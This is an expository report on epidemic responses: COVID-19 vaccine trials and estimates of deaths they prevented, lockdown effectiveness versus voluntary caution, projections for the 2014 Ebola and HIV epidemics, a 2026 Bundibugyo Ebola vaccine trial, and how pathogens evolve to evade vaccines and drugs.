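Other waits had a fixed length, such as the 28 days between each participant's first injection and the point when researchers began counting cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Researchers could avoid the wait for infections by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. A British study infected healthy young adults in 2021, but researchers can learn little from such a study about older people, who were most likely to die.

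The trials also left important questions open. They measured illness, so they could not show how well the vaccines prevented transmission. Severe cases were rare, with only ten after the first dose in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, nine of them in the placebo group. Once the vaccines were authorized, it was hard to justify withholding them from people who had received a placebo, and *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that vaccinating these people made a long-term blinded comparison impossible.

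### Less harm, but continued transmission

By the time Britain began vaccinating the public, countries had reported more than 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths. The vaccines came too late for the first waves, when governments had to rely on measures such as isolation, tracing and restrictions on contact. Design took only two days, so speeding it up could hardly have made the vaccines arrive in time.

Early results suggested that vaccination might still end transmission. *Shooting at a Moving Target* cites a study of American health and frontline workers in which two doses reduced infections by 90 percent, including those without symptoms. If a share p of people are vaccinated and the vaccine prevents a fraction E of infections, then

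R = R0 × (1 − p × E).

With an R0 of 3 and E at 90 percent, vaccinating 74 percent of people brings R down to 1. But with an R0 of 6 and E at 60 percent, R is 2.4 even if everyone is vaccinated. COVID-19 moved towards the second case as protection against infection faded and more transmissible variants spread. Protection against severe illness lasted longer, so the vaccines kept preventing deaths while the virus circulated.

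Poor countries waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines. COVAX, an international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to supply enough for 20 percent of each country's population by the end of 2021, and WHO set a target of 40 percent. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the world missed both targets because of vaccine shortages. By early November 2021, half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than 5 percent of people in low-income countries had.

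The advance purchases that sped up development contributed to this delay, because rich governments had reserved much of the early supply. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India restricted exports during a severe wave of infections in spring 2021. Watson's team estimated that if every low-income country had reached the 20 percent target, vaccination there would have prevented 45 percent more deaths than it did, and that reaching 40 percent would have more than doubled the number prevented.

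### How many deaths vaccination prevented

Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccination saved differ widely. Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 million in 185 countries and territories between December 2020 and December 2021 based on reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million worldwide from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million.

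The gap is even larger than it looks, because Ioannidis's team covered a longer period. They estimated that 57 percent of the lives saved were saved after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year that Watson's team studied, which is a thirteenth of Watson's lower figure.

Watson's team fitted a transmission model to each country's deaths and then ran it again without vaccines. This method captures indirect benefits, such as infections prevented because vaccinated people did not pass on the virus, which made up about a fifth of the team's higher estimate. But the second run kept people's contacts at their actual level. With deaths several times higher than they were, many people would have stayed at home and some governments would have imposed new restrictions. The model of cautious behaviour by Weitz and others suggests that this reaction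 could be large. Leaving it out makes the estimate too high, although the restrictions would have done harm of their own.

Ioannidis's team used a simpler calculation. They estimated how many vaccinated people would have been infected, then multiplied by the share who would have died without the vaccine and by the vaccine's effectiveness against death. The calculation leaves out vaccination's effect on transmission, so the estimate is too low if that effect was substantial. They also assumed a lower death rate among infected people than many other researchers had estimated.

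Estimates of how many lives vaccination saved depend heavily on the assumed fatality rate and vaccine effectiveness. Suppose a billion vaccinated people would have caught the virus. If 0.5 percent of them would have died without the vaccine, and vaccination prevented 90 percent of those deaths, it saved 4.5 million lives. If the figures were 0.2 percent and 60 percent, it saved 1.2 million.

Studies of fewer countries fit the higher estimates better. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccination prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021, more than Ioannidis's implied figure for the whole world at about that time. *Anatomy of the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination campaign in Italy* estimates that it prevented 29,350 deaths in Italy up to early July 2021, about half the number reported there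 in the same period, but the middle half of its simulations ranged from 16,454 to 42,826. These studies also compare reality with a simulated epidemic without vaccines, so they may share some of the upward bias. The true total for the first year probably lies between the two global estimates, and the low end of Ioannidis's range is still more than a million lives saved.

### The 100 Days Mission

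In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against emerging diseases, proposed a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. The G7 countries endorsed the goal, known as the 100 Days Mission. For COVID-19, the hundredth day after the virus's genome was published was 20 April 2020. Countries had confirmed about 2.3 million cases by then, and more than 60 million by the time Britain authorized a vaccine.

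In 2020, the Pfizer-BioNTech trial alone took more than 100 days to give its first result, so the plan for meeting this target moves work to before the outbreak. Researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for each important family of viruses, and manufacturers would keep production lines ready. Regulators could then authorize an adapted vaccine for emergency use based on immune responses and early safety data, while an efficacy trial continued. Early authorization is reasonable if the prototype has already worked against a close relative of the new virus. Otherwise, a government might give millions of people a vaccine that does not protect them, and lose their trust when they find out.

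The 2026 epidemic of Bundibugyo Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how far the world is from the target. The government declared the outbreak on 15 May, and the first volunteer received the vaccine from Oxford and the Serum Institute about 70 days later. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) announced that the vaccine entered efficacy testing on 30 November, day 199. The COVID-19 vaccines reached these stages on days 65 and 198.

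Developers of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines could build on two technologies already used in billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines. Oxford's candidate uses a modified chimpanzee virus to carry instructions for a Bundibugyo protein, and Moderna's uses mRNA. But researchers had done much less work on Bundibugyo. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that they had concentrated on the Zaire species because Bundibugyo had caused only two earlier outbreaks.

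The comparison with 2020 is imperfect because the Ebola count starts with a declared outbreak and the 2020 count with a published genome. It is also harder to run a trial in eastern Congo, where armed groups are active, than in most American cities. Still, the delay was harmful. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reported 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths by 29 November.

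The ring trial, called Tumaini, may save time because it can test several vaccines under one plan. It opened on 26 October with Ervebo, the Zaire vaccine, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). When Oxford's vaccine was ready five weeks later, the investigators could add it to the running trial. Moderna's doses had also reached the country by then.

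### Vaccine policy in 2025 and 2026

The US government paid for much of the work on mRNA vaccines in 2020 but has since stopped funding some of it. In May 2025 it cancelled Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August the US health department, HHS, announced it was winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It allowed a few late-stage contracts to finish and exempted other uses of mRNA in the department.

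Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. He promised to fund vaccines that would keep working as viruses mutate, and his department gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. Kennedy had a point, since protection against catching COVID-19 did fade, but the vaccines' main achievement was preventing deaths. Mutation also makes whole-virus vaccines less effective. Manufacturers regularly update flu vaccines, including those made from whole viruses grown in eggs. The decision also gave little weight to speed, the main reason to want mRNA vaccines in a pandemic.

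American policy has moved in both directions since then. In early 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* that the agency later relented and that its scientists pointed out weaknesses in the data before an advisory meeting in June. The advisers unanimously supported the vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. The US State Department also helps fund the CEPI programme behind the Tumaini trial, which Moderna's mRNA vaccine is due to join.

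Governments have also tried to agree in advance on how to share information and vaccines. On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement, but the United States had left the negotiations. The agreement cannot take effect until countries agree on an annex about sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines and drugs companies make using them.

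*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African countries want vaccine sharing to be as binding as pathogen sharing. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Other negotiators have suggested that companies may be able to obtain sequences anyway. Pakistan replied that countries will share quickly and confidently only when they can see what they get in return.

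Each side can draw on the experience of COVID-19. Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because researchers had put the genome online for anyone to use, and signing a contract first could have taken longer than the design did. But open access to the genome did not give poor countries early access to the vaccines, and a government that expects to wait for vaccines again has less reason to publish quickly. In November 2026 the negotiators said they aimed to finish the annex in time for WHO's annual assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

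## How much of the decline organized responses caused

Every epidemic eventually stops growing, and governments tend to act hardest when it is near its worst. Infections may therefore fall soon after a new measure even if it did nothing. To credit a response with the decline, researchers have to estimate how the epidemic would have gone without it.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

When hospitals fill up, ministers issue orders and frightened people stay at home. Immunity is growing at the same time, and the weather may be changing. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, add that measures interact with each other and that new variants alter the virus itself. A simplified formula for one variant is

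R = R0 × s × c × w,

where s is the share of people still susceptible, c is the amount of contact relative to normal and w is the effect of the season.

Suppose R0 is 3 and R has fallen to 0.9, so the three factors multiply to 0.3. People may have cut their contacts by 70 percent while nothing else changed. Or 20 percent of people may have become immune, warmer weather may have cut transmission by 10 percent, and contacts may have fallen by only 58 percent. Even if researchers know how far contacts fell, they still have to work out how much of that drop was due to fear and how much to orders.

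### European lockdowns in spring 2020

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. Most infections had gone undetected, so the researchers estimated them from the deaths that followed weeks later. They assumed that R changed only when a government introduced one of five measures: advice to keep apart, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events and lockdown. They also assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect in every country, except that the last one introduced in a country could have its own effect there.

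In Europe, R fell from an estimated average of 3.8 to 0.66, a cut of 82 percent, while only an estimated 3.2 to 4.0 percent of people had caught the virus. R fell largely because people changed their behaviour. Immunity can explain little of the decline, since if 4 percent of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, R falls only from 3.8 to about 3.6. Spring weather may have helped, but it would have had to cut transmission by about four-fifths within weeks to account for the decline alone.

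Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that the measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths, compared with a simulation in which people never changed their behaviour. That is about 0.8 percent of the population of the 11 countries, so if the virus killed 1 percent of those it infected, roughly four-fifths of the population would have caught it by early May in the simulation. People would be very unlikely to keep mixing normally during such an outbreak. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that this made their estimate too high, although they also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused.

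The most disputed claim was that lockdown had an identifiable effect of its own, an 81 percent cut in transmission. Critics reran the model's code and looked at Sweden, which never locked down but where R also fell below 1. To fit the Swedish data, the model had to attribute a 71 percent reduction to Sweden's ban on public events, although the same measure had an average effect of less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. The ban was the last measure Sweden introduced, while most of the other countries introduced lockdown last. When the critics changed which measure came last in Sweden, the model attributed most of the reduction to the new last measure. Such a change can be reasonable, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban.

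The 11 governments had introduced their measures so close together that data on deaths could not show the effect of each measure. The critics accepted that the combined measures had reduced transmission.

The timing is also disputed. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* presents evidence that fatal infections in Britain were already falling before the lockdown of 23 March, whereas Flaxman's team estimated that they rose until the day before. The paper points out that the team's model held R constant between measures and favoured a few large changes over several small ones. An earlier peak could still be partly due to the government's response, because Britain had advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and closed pubs on 20 March.

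### Orders and voluntary caution

Comparing neighbouring places under different rules can separate the effect of orders from the effect of fear. In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses to compare places in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a county or state border, where people faced a similar epidemic and sometimes different orders. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 points.

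Visits also began to fall before the orders, according to NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*. Chicago Booth, the economists' business school, reports that activity fell by only 8 percent when governments imposed stay-at-home orders and rose by only 5 percent when they repealed them. In an update for the Becker Friedman Institute, the two economists found similarly modest effects in two later periods. They also found that people visited businesses less where more residents had died.

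This is good evidence that most of the fall in shopping was voluntary, but weaker evidence about infections, because a shop visit may carry much less risk than a party or a shift in a meat-packing plant. An order in one county may also frighten people in the next, which would make its measured effect too small. Much of the fear depended on organized work, since people learned about local deaths from health authorities that tested patients and published the results. Syverson does not conclude that lockdowns are ineffective. People have less reason to avoid infecting strangers than to avoid falling ill themselves, so voluntary caution may be less than a community needs.

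Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021), in *The lockdown effect*, compared Sweden, which did not lock down, with a weighted combination of countries that did, chosen to resemble Sweden before their lockdowns. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish infections by about 75 percent and deaths by 38 percent in the first half of 2020. Swedes had also limited their activities considerably without an order, though less than people under lockdown. The estimate assumes that the other countries would have followed Sweden's course if they had not locked down, which nobody can check.

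*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports estimates that still differ widely. In one study, limiting gatherings to ten people cut the reproduction number, R, by 42 percent, closing schools and universities cut it by 38 percent, and stay-at-home orders cut it by a further 13 percent. Another analysis concluded that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 2 to 3 percent.

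A small additional effect can still matter a great deal when R is close to 1. With an R0 of 3, the limit on gatherings and the closures would together reduce R to 1.08. Adding the stay-at-home order would reduce it to 0.94, so the epidemic would shrink instead of growing.

The best recent evidence on behaviour comes from *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bussemakers, Giardina and de Bruin, 2026), which combined nearly 1.3 million survey responses with 962 days of phone data from the Netherlands. Dutch people generally became more careful as hospital admissions rose, even without new rules. Accounting for this removed between a third and all of the apparent effect of official advice on testing. Some orders had a clear effect of their own. Closing restaurants, cultural venues and non-essential shops greatly reduced recreational trips, but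 limiting the hours of essential shops did not reduce visits to them.

Less movement does not always mean less transmission. Trauer, Shipman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic*, fitted models to data from 122 countries. Movement helped explain short-term changes in transmission in most of Western Europe and North America, but for 47 countries the model did better without it. Phone data may not represent poorer populations well, or transmission there may have happened mostly in homes and crowded neighbourhoods.

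Researchers seldom designed measures to be evaluated. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, found 97 studies of British measures, of which 85 were modelling studies and only two were randomized trials. They judged that the evidence suggested lockdown had a protective effect, but with low certainty.

### The 2014 Ebola projection

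In September 2014, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues) projected for the CDC that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). The reported total is best compared with the 550,000 projection, which also excludes unreported cases and is still about 19 times as large.

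The projection was a poor estimate of what would have happened without outside help, so the difference between it and the actual number of cases is not a reliable count of the cases that the international response prevented. The response was large, however, and the CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) attributes the lower numbers to treatment units, isolation at home, safe burials and changes in behaviour.

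Part of the problem was extrapolation. Cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. At that rate, they would double between five and six times from the end of September to 20 January, growing about 49-fold. If the doubling time had lengthened to 30 days, growth would have been 13-fold. The model had predicted case counts in early September to within 9 percent, but those counts came only about two weeks after its last data. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to project no more than about three months ahead, and the January figure was nearly five months ahead.

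Ebola also spread in clusters. Chowell and colleagues report that family and extended family could account for more than 70 percent of transmission. An infection that passes mainly among relatives soon has few relatives left to infect, even when almost everyone else in the country is susceptible. National totals looked exponential because the virus kept reaching new districts, even though growth within each district slowed after a few generations of infection. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention.

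People also changed their behaviour. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* simulated the epidemic in a Liberian county where aid workers had added treatment beds. With the extra beds but no change in behaviour, a model fitted to cases in June and July predicted a median of 13,411 cases by November, far more than occurred. Adding a gradual rise in awareness made the model fit well. Organized campaigns produced some of that awareness, so the result does not separate the effect of the response from that of spontaneous caution.

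General immunity played almost no part in the decline, since fewer than 0.2 percent of people in the three countries had a reported infection. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, asked whether cases fell because the people at unusually high risk had already been infected. They could reproduce the national totals only if a small group faced more than 1,000 times the normal risk and accounted for nearly half of all cases. Health workers, the obvious candidates for such a group, faced about 100 times the normal risk and accounted for less than a tenth of cases. Uekermann and colleagues concluded that uneven risk probably could not explain the decline without behaviour change and other interventions.

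The projection may also have helped to prevent what it described. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of the CDC's role, calls the projection key to the speed and scale of the response. In one scenario, treatment capacity started to expand in late September and new cases peaked at 1,335 a day. Starting a month later raised the peak to 4,178. The response probably saved many lives by isolating patients and making burials safe, but subtracting the actual toll from the projection does not show how many.

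### Late and partial responses

If countermeasures work, delaying them causes avoidable harm. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that Britain's public inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concludes that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, and that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

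The figure of 23,000 comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, which estimated that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), and that a lockdown a week later would have raised them to 132,800. The inquiry left the range out of its executive summary. In a letter to the statistics regulator, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, it replied that the omission did not change its finding, which rested on all the evidence it had heard.

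*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a different model and estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Both estimates assume that people would have responded to an earlier order much as they did to the real one. But fewer people had died by then and the public may have been less frightened, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

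The response to HIV took decades, and AIDS has killed more than 40 million people. By the time doctors first described AIDS in 1981, the virus had already spread widely, because infected people usually feel well for years. Effective combinations of drugs arrived in the mid-1990s. They suppress the virus, which also keeps patients from passing it on. Thompson and colleagues partly credit universal test-and-treat programmes, which start treatment as soon as someone tests positive, with changing the course of the pandemic, but WHO did not recommend treatment for everyone with HIV until 2015.

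A long generation interval does not guarantee an effective response. Responders to HIV had far more time between generations of infection than COVID-19 tracers did, but they could not identify most of the people spreading the virus, and for years they had no treatment that stopped transmission.

Early HIV forecasts were also too high, and again the response does not explain the whole gap. *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* notes that total US AIDS cases in the 1980s grew roughly with the cube of time, whereas most modellers had expected exponential growth. Under cubic growth, each doubling takes longer than the last. Uekermann and colleagues cite later work that attributes much of the slowdown to large differences in risk between people.

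### Which cases give the strongest evidence

Randomized trials give the clearest answer because both groups face the same season, news and epidemic. But they usually test whether a tool works, not whether it ended an epidemic. A natural experiment, such as the English spreadsheet error, comes close to randomization if chance decided whose contacts were traced late.

Containment is strong evidence when almost everyone is still susceptible, because immunity cannot then be the explanation. Luck can also be ruled out if the outbreak was large. In the simplest model, the chance that n separate infections all die out without intervention is

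(1/R0)ⁿ.

With an R0 of 3, the chance that an outbreak dies out by luck is 33 percent if it starts with one infection and 0.4 percent if it starts with five. Chains of infection die out more easily when a few people cause most transmission, but even if each chain had a 75 percent chance of dying out, the chance that 100 would all end by luck is less than one in a trillion. Caution and season are still possible explanations, but they become less plausible if containment succeeds in several climates.

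Eradication is even harder to attribute to causes other than organized responses, because the disease does not return in any country or season, even after people stop fearing it.

The table ranks the main cases by how well the evidence supports the claim that organized action greatly reduced disease.

| Rank | Case | Main evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smallpox eradication | No natural transmission anywhere since 1977 | How much mass vaccination and containment each contributed |
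| 2 | SARS in 2003 | Large outbreaks ended in several places with almost everyone susceptible | Which measures besides isolation mattered |
| 3 | COVID-19 vaccines | Large randomized trials | How many deaths they prevented worldwide |
| 4 | COVID-19 elimination in New Zealand | Transmission ended while most people were susceptible | How much depended on being an island |
| 5 | Ebola ring trial in Guinea | Randomized clusters | Few cases and a disputed comparison |
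| 6 | Contact tracing in England | An accidental delay that affected some areas more than others | Whether the effect was large or small |
| 7 | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 | Transmission ended with fewer than 0.2% of people reported infected | The roles of caution and clustering |
| 8 | European lockdowns in 2020 | R fell below 1 with about 4% of people infected | How much people would have done without orders |
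| 9 | HIV | Treatment prevents transmission | How much of the slowdown came from uneven risk |

Lockdowns rank low because the dispute is about orders. The evidence that changed behaviour ended Europe's first wave is much stronger.

This list is a poor guide to how often organized responses succeed, because people rarely remember an outbreak that health workers stopped at ten cases. Suppose 100 travellers each bring home an infection with an R0 of 3. In the simple model, about 33 of the resulting chains of infection die out by chance. If health workers stop 60 of the other 67, seven become epidemics. The public may remember only those seven and conclude that the health service always fails, while a health minister may credit the service with ending all 93 of the others. Its success rate is 60 out of 67, or about 90 percent. To estimate that rate for real outbreaks, researchers would need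 a record compiled before anyone knew how the outbreaks would end, and a way to tell which would have died out on their own.

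## How pathogens adapt to countermeasures

A countermeasure that stops one version of a pathogen may fail against a later one. Pathogens make errors when they copy their genes, and some of these errors help them spread despite a vaccine, drug or test. Some malaria parasites, for example, have lost the gene for a protein that common rapid tests detect, so the tests miss them.

A pathogen that spreads quickly may still adapt slowly, and vice versa. Measles spreads faster than almost any other disease, yet its vaccine still works more than 60 years after its introduction. HIV spreads slowly through a population but can evolve resistance to a single drug within months in one patient. Doubling times measure only spread. The speed of adaptation depends on how many copies of the pathogen exist, how often copying errors occur, and how many errors it takes to get past the countermeasure.

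### A search without foresight

Mutation produces variants at random, and the ones that reproduce best in present conditions become more common. If a patient carries N copies of a virus, each particular mutation appears in a fraction μ of copies, and escaping a drug takes k particular mutations, then the expected number of copies that can already escape is

N × μᵏ.

Suppose a patient carries a billion copies of a pathogen, and the chance that a copy has a given mutation is one in 100,000. If one mutation is enough for resistance, about 10,000 copies can resist the drug before treatment starts. The expected number of resistant copies falls to 0.1 if resistance takes two mutations, and to one in a million if it takes three.

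A pathogen can also accumulate mutations one at a time, but each intermediate version has to survive and reproduce. Natural selection does not favor a harmful mutation for benefits it might bring later. A combination of mutations that would spread very well may therefore never arise, because the versions leading to it die out.

Defenders try far fewer things than pathogens do. *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (Kennedy and Read, 2020) reports that at least 198 COVID-19 vaccines were in development in November 2020, while one infected person can carry billions of copies of the virus. But researchers can work out in advance which designs are likely to succeed, and once one succeeds, manufacturers can copy it for the whole world. A useful mutation usually spreads only to the descendants of the microbe in which it arose, but bacteria can pass genes to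 each other, and two variants that infect the same person can recombine. Public Health Ontario's *SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance in Ontario* (2026) gives the example of XFG, a COVID-19 variant formed from two others.

### The variants of SARS-CoV-2

*A Glimpse on the Evolution of RNA Viruses* reports that the COVID-19 virus evolved almost neutrally during its first 11 months in people, meaning that most of its mutations made little difference. In late 2020, researchers in Britain noticed a fast-growing variant, later called Alpha, with an unusually large number of changes. *Nanobodies targeting SARS-CoV-2 variants* explains that one of them altered a single amino acid in the spike and made it bind more tightly to human cells. Alpha appeared before vaccination began, so vaccination cannot have produced it. Many researchers suspect it evolved during a long infection in someone with weak immunity,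 where the virus could collect mutations for months without having to reach another person.

Delta replaced Alpha in 2021 because it was more transmissible and had some ability to evade immunity. Omicron then replaced Delta. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron is an immune escape variant* notes that two other variants, Beta and Gamma, evaded immunity but never dominated globally.

The vaccination formula, R = R0 × (1 − p × E), also shows why immune evasion might matter little at first but a great deal later. Here p is the share of people who are immune in any way, and E is the fraction of infections with a given variant that their immunity prevents.

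A highly transmissible variant might have an R0 of 5 and an E of 90 percent, and an evasive one an R0 of 4 and an E of 40 percent. When 10 percent of people are immune, R is 4.6 for the transmissible variant and 3.8 for the evasive one. When 80 percent are immune, R is 1.4 for the transmissible variant and 2.7 for the evasive one. The evasive variant has the higher R once more than about a third of people are immune.

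*Infection- or vaccine mediated immunity reduces SARS-CoV-2 transmission* found in a hamster experiment that immunity from infection or vaccination reduced transmission but made Omicron more competitive. *Evolution of enhanced innate immune suppression by SARS-CoV-2 Omicron subvariants* suggests that the main pressure on the virus may have shifted from adapting to humans to escaping their immunity. Alpha, Delta and Omicron evolved separately from early strains. Later variants have descended from Omicron, and the first few of these were increasingly good at avoiding antibodies.

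The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine was 95 percent effective in its trial but much less effective against Omicron. Nick Andrews and colleagues estimated in 2022 that in England two doses were about 65 percent effective against symptomatic Omicron infection after a few weeks and about 9 percent after six months. The lower starting point probably reflects Omicron's mutations, but much of the later decline was fading immunity, which would have happened even if the virus had not evolved.

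Vaccine protection against severe disease lasted better. Days after WHO named Omicron, its *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021) stated that vaccines still reduced severe disease and death from every variant. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) reported that recent vaccination still added protection against severe illness, even among people who already had some immunity.

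One likely reason immunity protects better against severe illness than against infection is that severe illness takes days to develop, which gives immune memory time to respond. Antibodies can block an infection only if enough of them are present at exposure. T cells also recognize many fragments of the virus, and a new variant usually changes only some of them. WHO's advisers caution that they have little data on T-cell immunity to recent variants.

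### Updating the COVID-19 vaccines

South Africa reported Omicron to WHO on 24 November 2021, according to WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021). The FDA authorized the first American boosters adapted to it 280 days later, on 31 August 2022. Britain had authorized a Moderna version about two weeks earlier. The first COVID-19 vaccine had taken 335 days from the publication of the genome to US authorization, including a large efficacy trial. The update took only 55 days less, although it needed no such trial.

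Much of that time went into deciding whether an update was worthwhile and what it should contain. Moderna and Pfizer each tested experimental boosters based on BA.1, the first Omicron variant to spread widely, by comparing immune responses in about 600 people. The FDA's advisers did not vote to add an Omicron component until June. By August, BA.4 and BA.5 were causing most American cases.

The FDA authorized boosters aimed at BA.4 and BA.5 without waiting for human trial results on them, relying instead on human trials of the BA.1 version and on laboratory and animal data for the new one. This was reasonable because the manufacturing process was the same and regulators had long accepted similar changes to flu vaccines. Waiting could have left the vaccine another variant behind.

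WHO's advisers now meet twice a year to recommend a variant for vaccines. In May 2026 they kept LP.8.1, their choice from December, and listed XFG among the alternatives. Their chair presented the advice to the FDA's advisers on 28 May (Haagmans, *COVID-19 vaccine antigen composition, May 2026*). Three months later the FDA approved vaccines aimed at XFG, which was then causing about 40 percent of US cases, according to ABC News' *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2026).

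XFG's global share was already falling in May. In Ontario, another variant, PJ.2.1, rose from 3.1 percent of sequenced cases to 13.0 percent between two four-week periods ending in September. The 3.1 percent represents only about three cases, so the growth rate is uncertain. But by December PJ.2.1 was driving up cases in the United States, according to *A new Covid-19 variant is driving up cases in the US* (Goodman, 2026).

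A variant can evade antibodies and still fail to become dominant. Antibodies from animals exposed only to LP.8.1 or its close relatives did little against the COVID-19 variant BA.3.2. Yet when WHO's advisers met in May, BA.3.2 had not displaced other variants, apparently because it spread less well. Blood from people with a typical history of infections and vaccinations also reacted to both BA.3.2 and the LP.8.1 group. Varied exposure may give people a broader defence than any one vaccine does.

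### Choosing influenza strains

Health authorities have dealt with this problem for longer in influenza. Flu viruses change continually through antigenic drift, the gradual build-up of mutations that make existing antibodies less effective. The UK Health Security Agency's *Are we seeing an early flu season?* (2026) calls the resulting viruses "drifted strains".

Twice a year, WHO brings together experts from a global network of laboratories to review which strains are circulating and how well antibodies recognize them. Regulators and manufacturers use the experts' recommendations (WHO, 2026). The experts choose strains in February for northern-hemisphere vaccines given from about October, and in September for southern-hemisphere vaccines given from about the following May.

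The flu virus keeps changing between the choice of a vaccine strain and the start of vaccination. In *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza*, Bloom (2026) reports that one surface protein of H3N2, a common type of flu, has accumulated more than 45 mutations in 18 years. That is about 2.5 a year, or one or two during that interval. Even one or two can matter, because mutations tend to become established in the parts of the protein that antibodies attack.

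Updating flu vaccines on a fixed schedule avoids months of argument over whether to update them, but it forces the experts to guess. Bloom's group is developing a faster way to measure how well human blood neutralizes many strains at once. Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?* (2026) reports that scientists think such measurements could improve predictions of which new strains are dangerous.

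Vaccines have not caused most of the flu virus's antigenic drift. Infection also leaves people immune, so the virus would keep changing even if nobody were vaccinated. Vaccination reduces illness without ending transmission, and health agencies have to repeat it every year.

### Why drugs fail more often than vaccines

Most vaccines do not need frequent updates, but pathogens usually become resistant to a drug within years. Penicillin was widely available by prescription in 1946. By 1948, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from one British hospital were resistant to it, according to *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018).

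The same two biologists proposed an explanation in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017). Doctors usually give a drug once a patient is ill, when the pathogen has already multiplied and diversified. A vaccine prepares the immune system beforehand and keeps the pathogen's numbers low. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduced the amount of virus at least 1,000-fold, which would cut the expected number of escape mutants by the same factor in the formula above. Early action also makes partial resistance less useful. A slightly resistant microbe may spread for a few extra days from a patient who starts treatment late, but it gains nothing if a vaccinated person's immune system clears it before that person becomes infectious.

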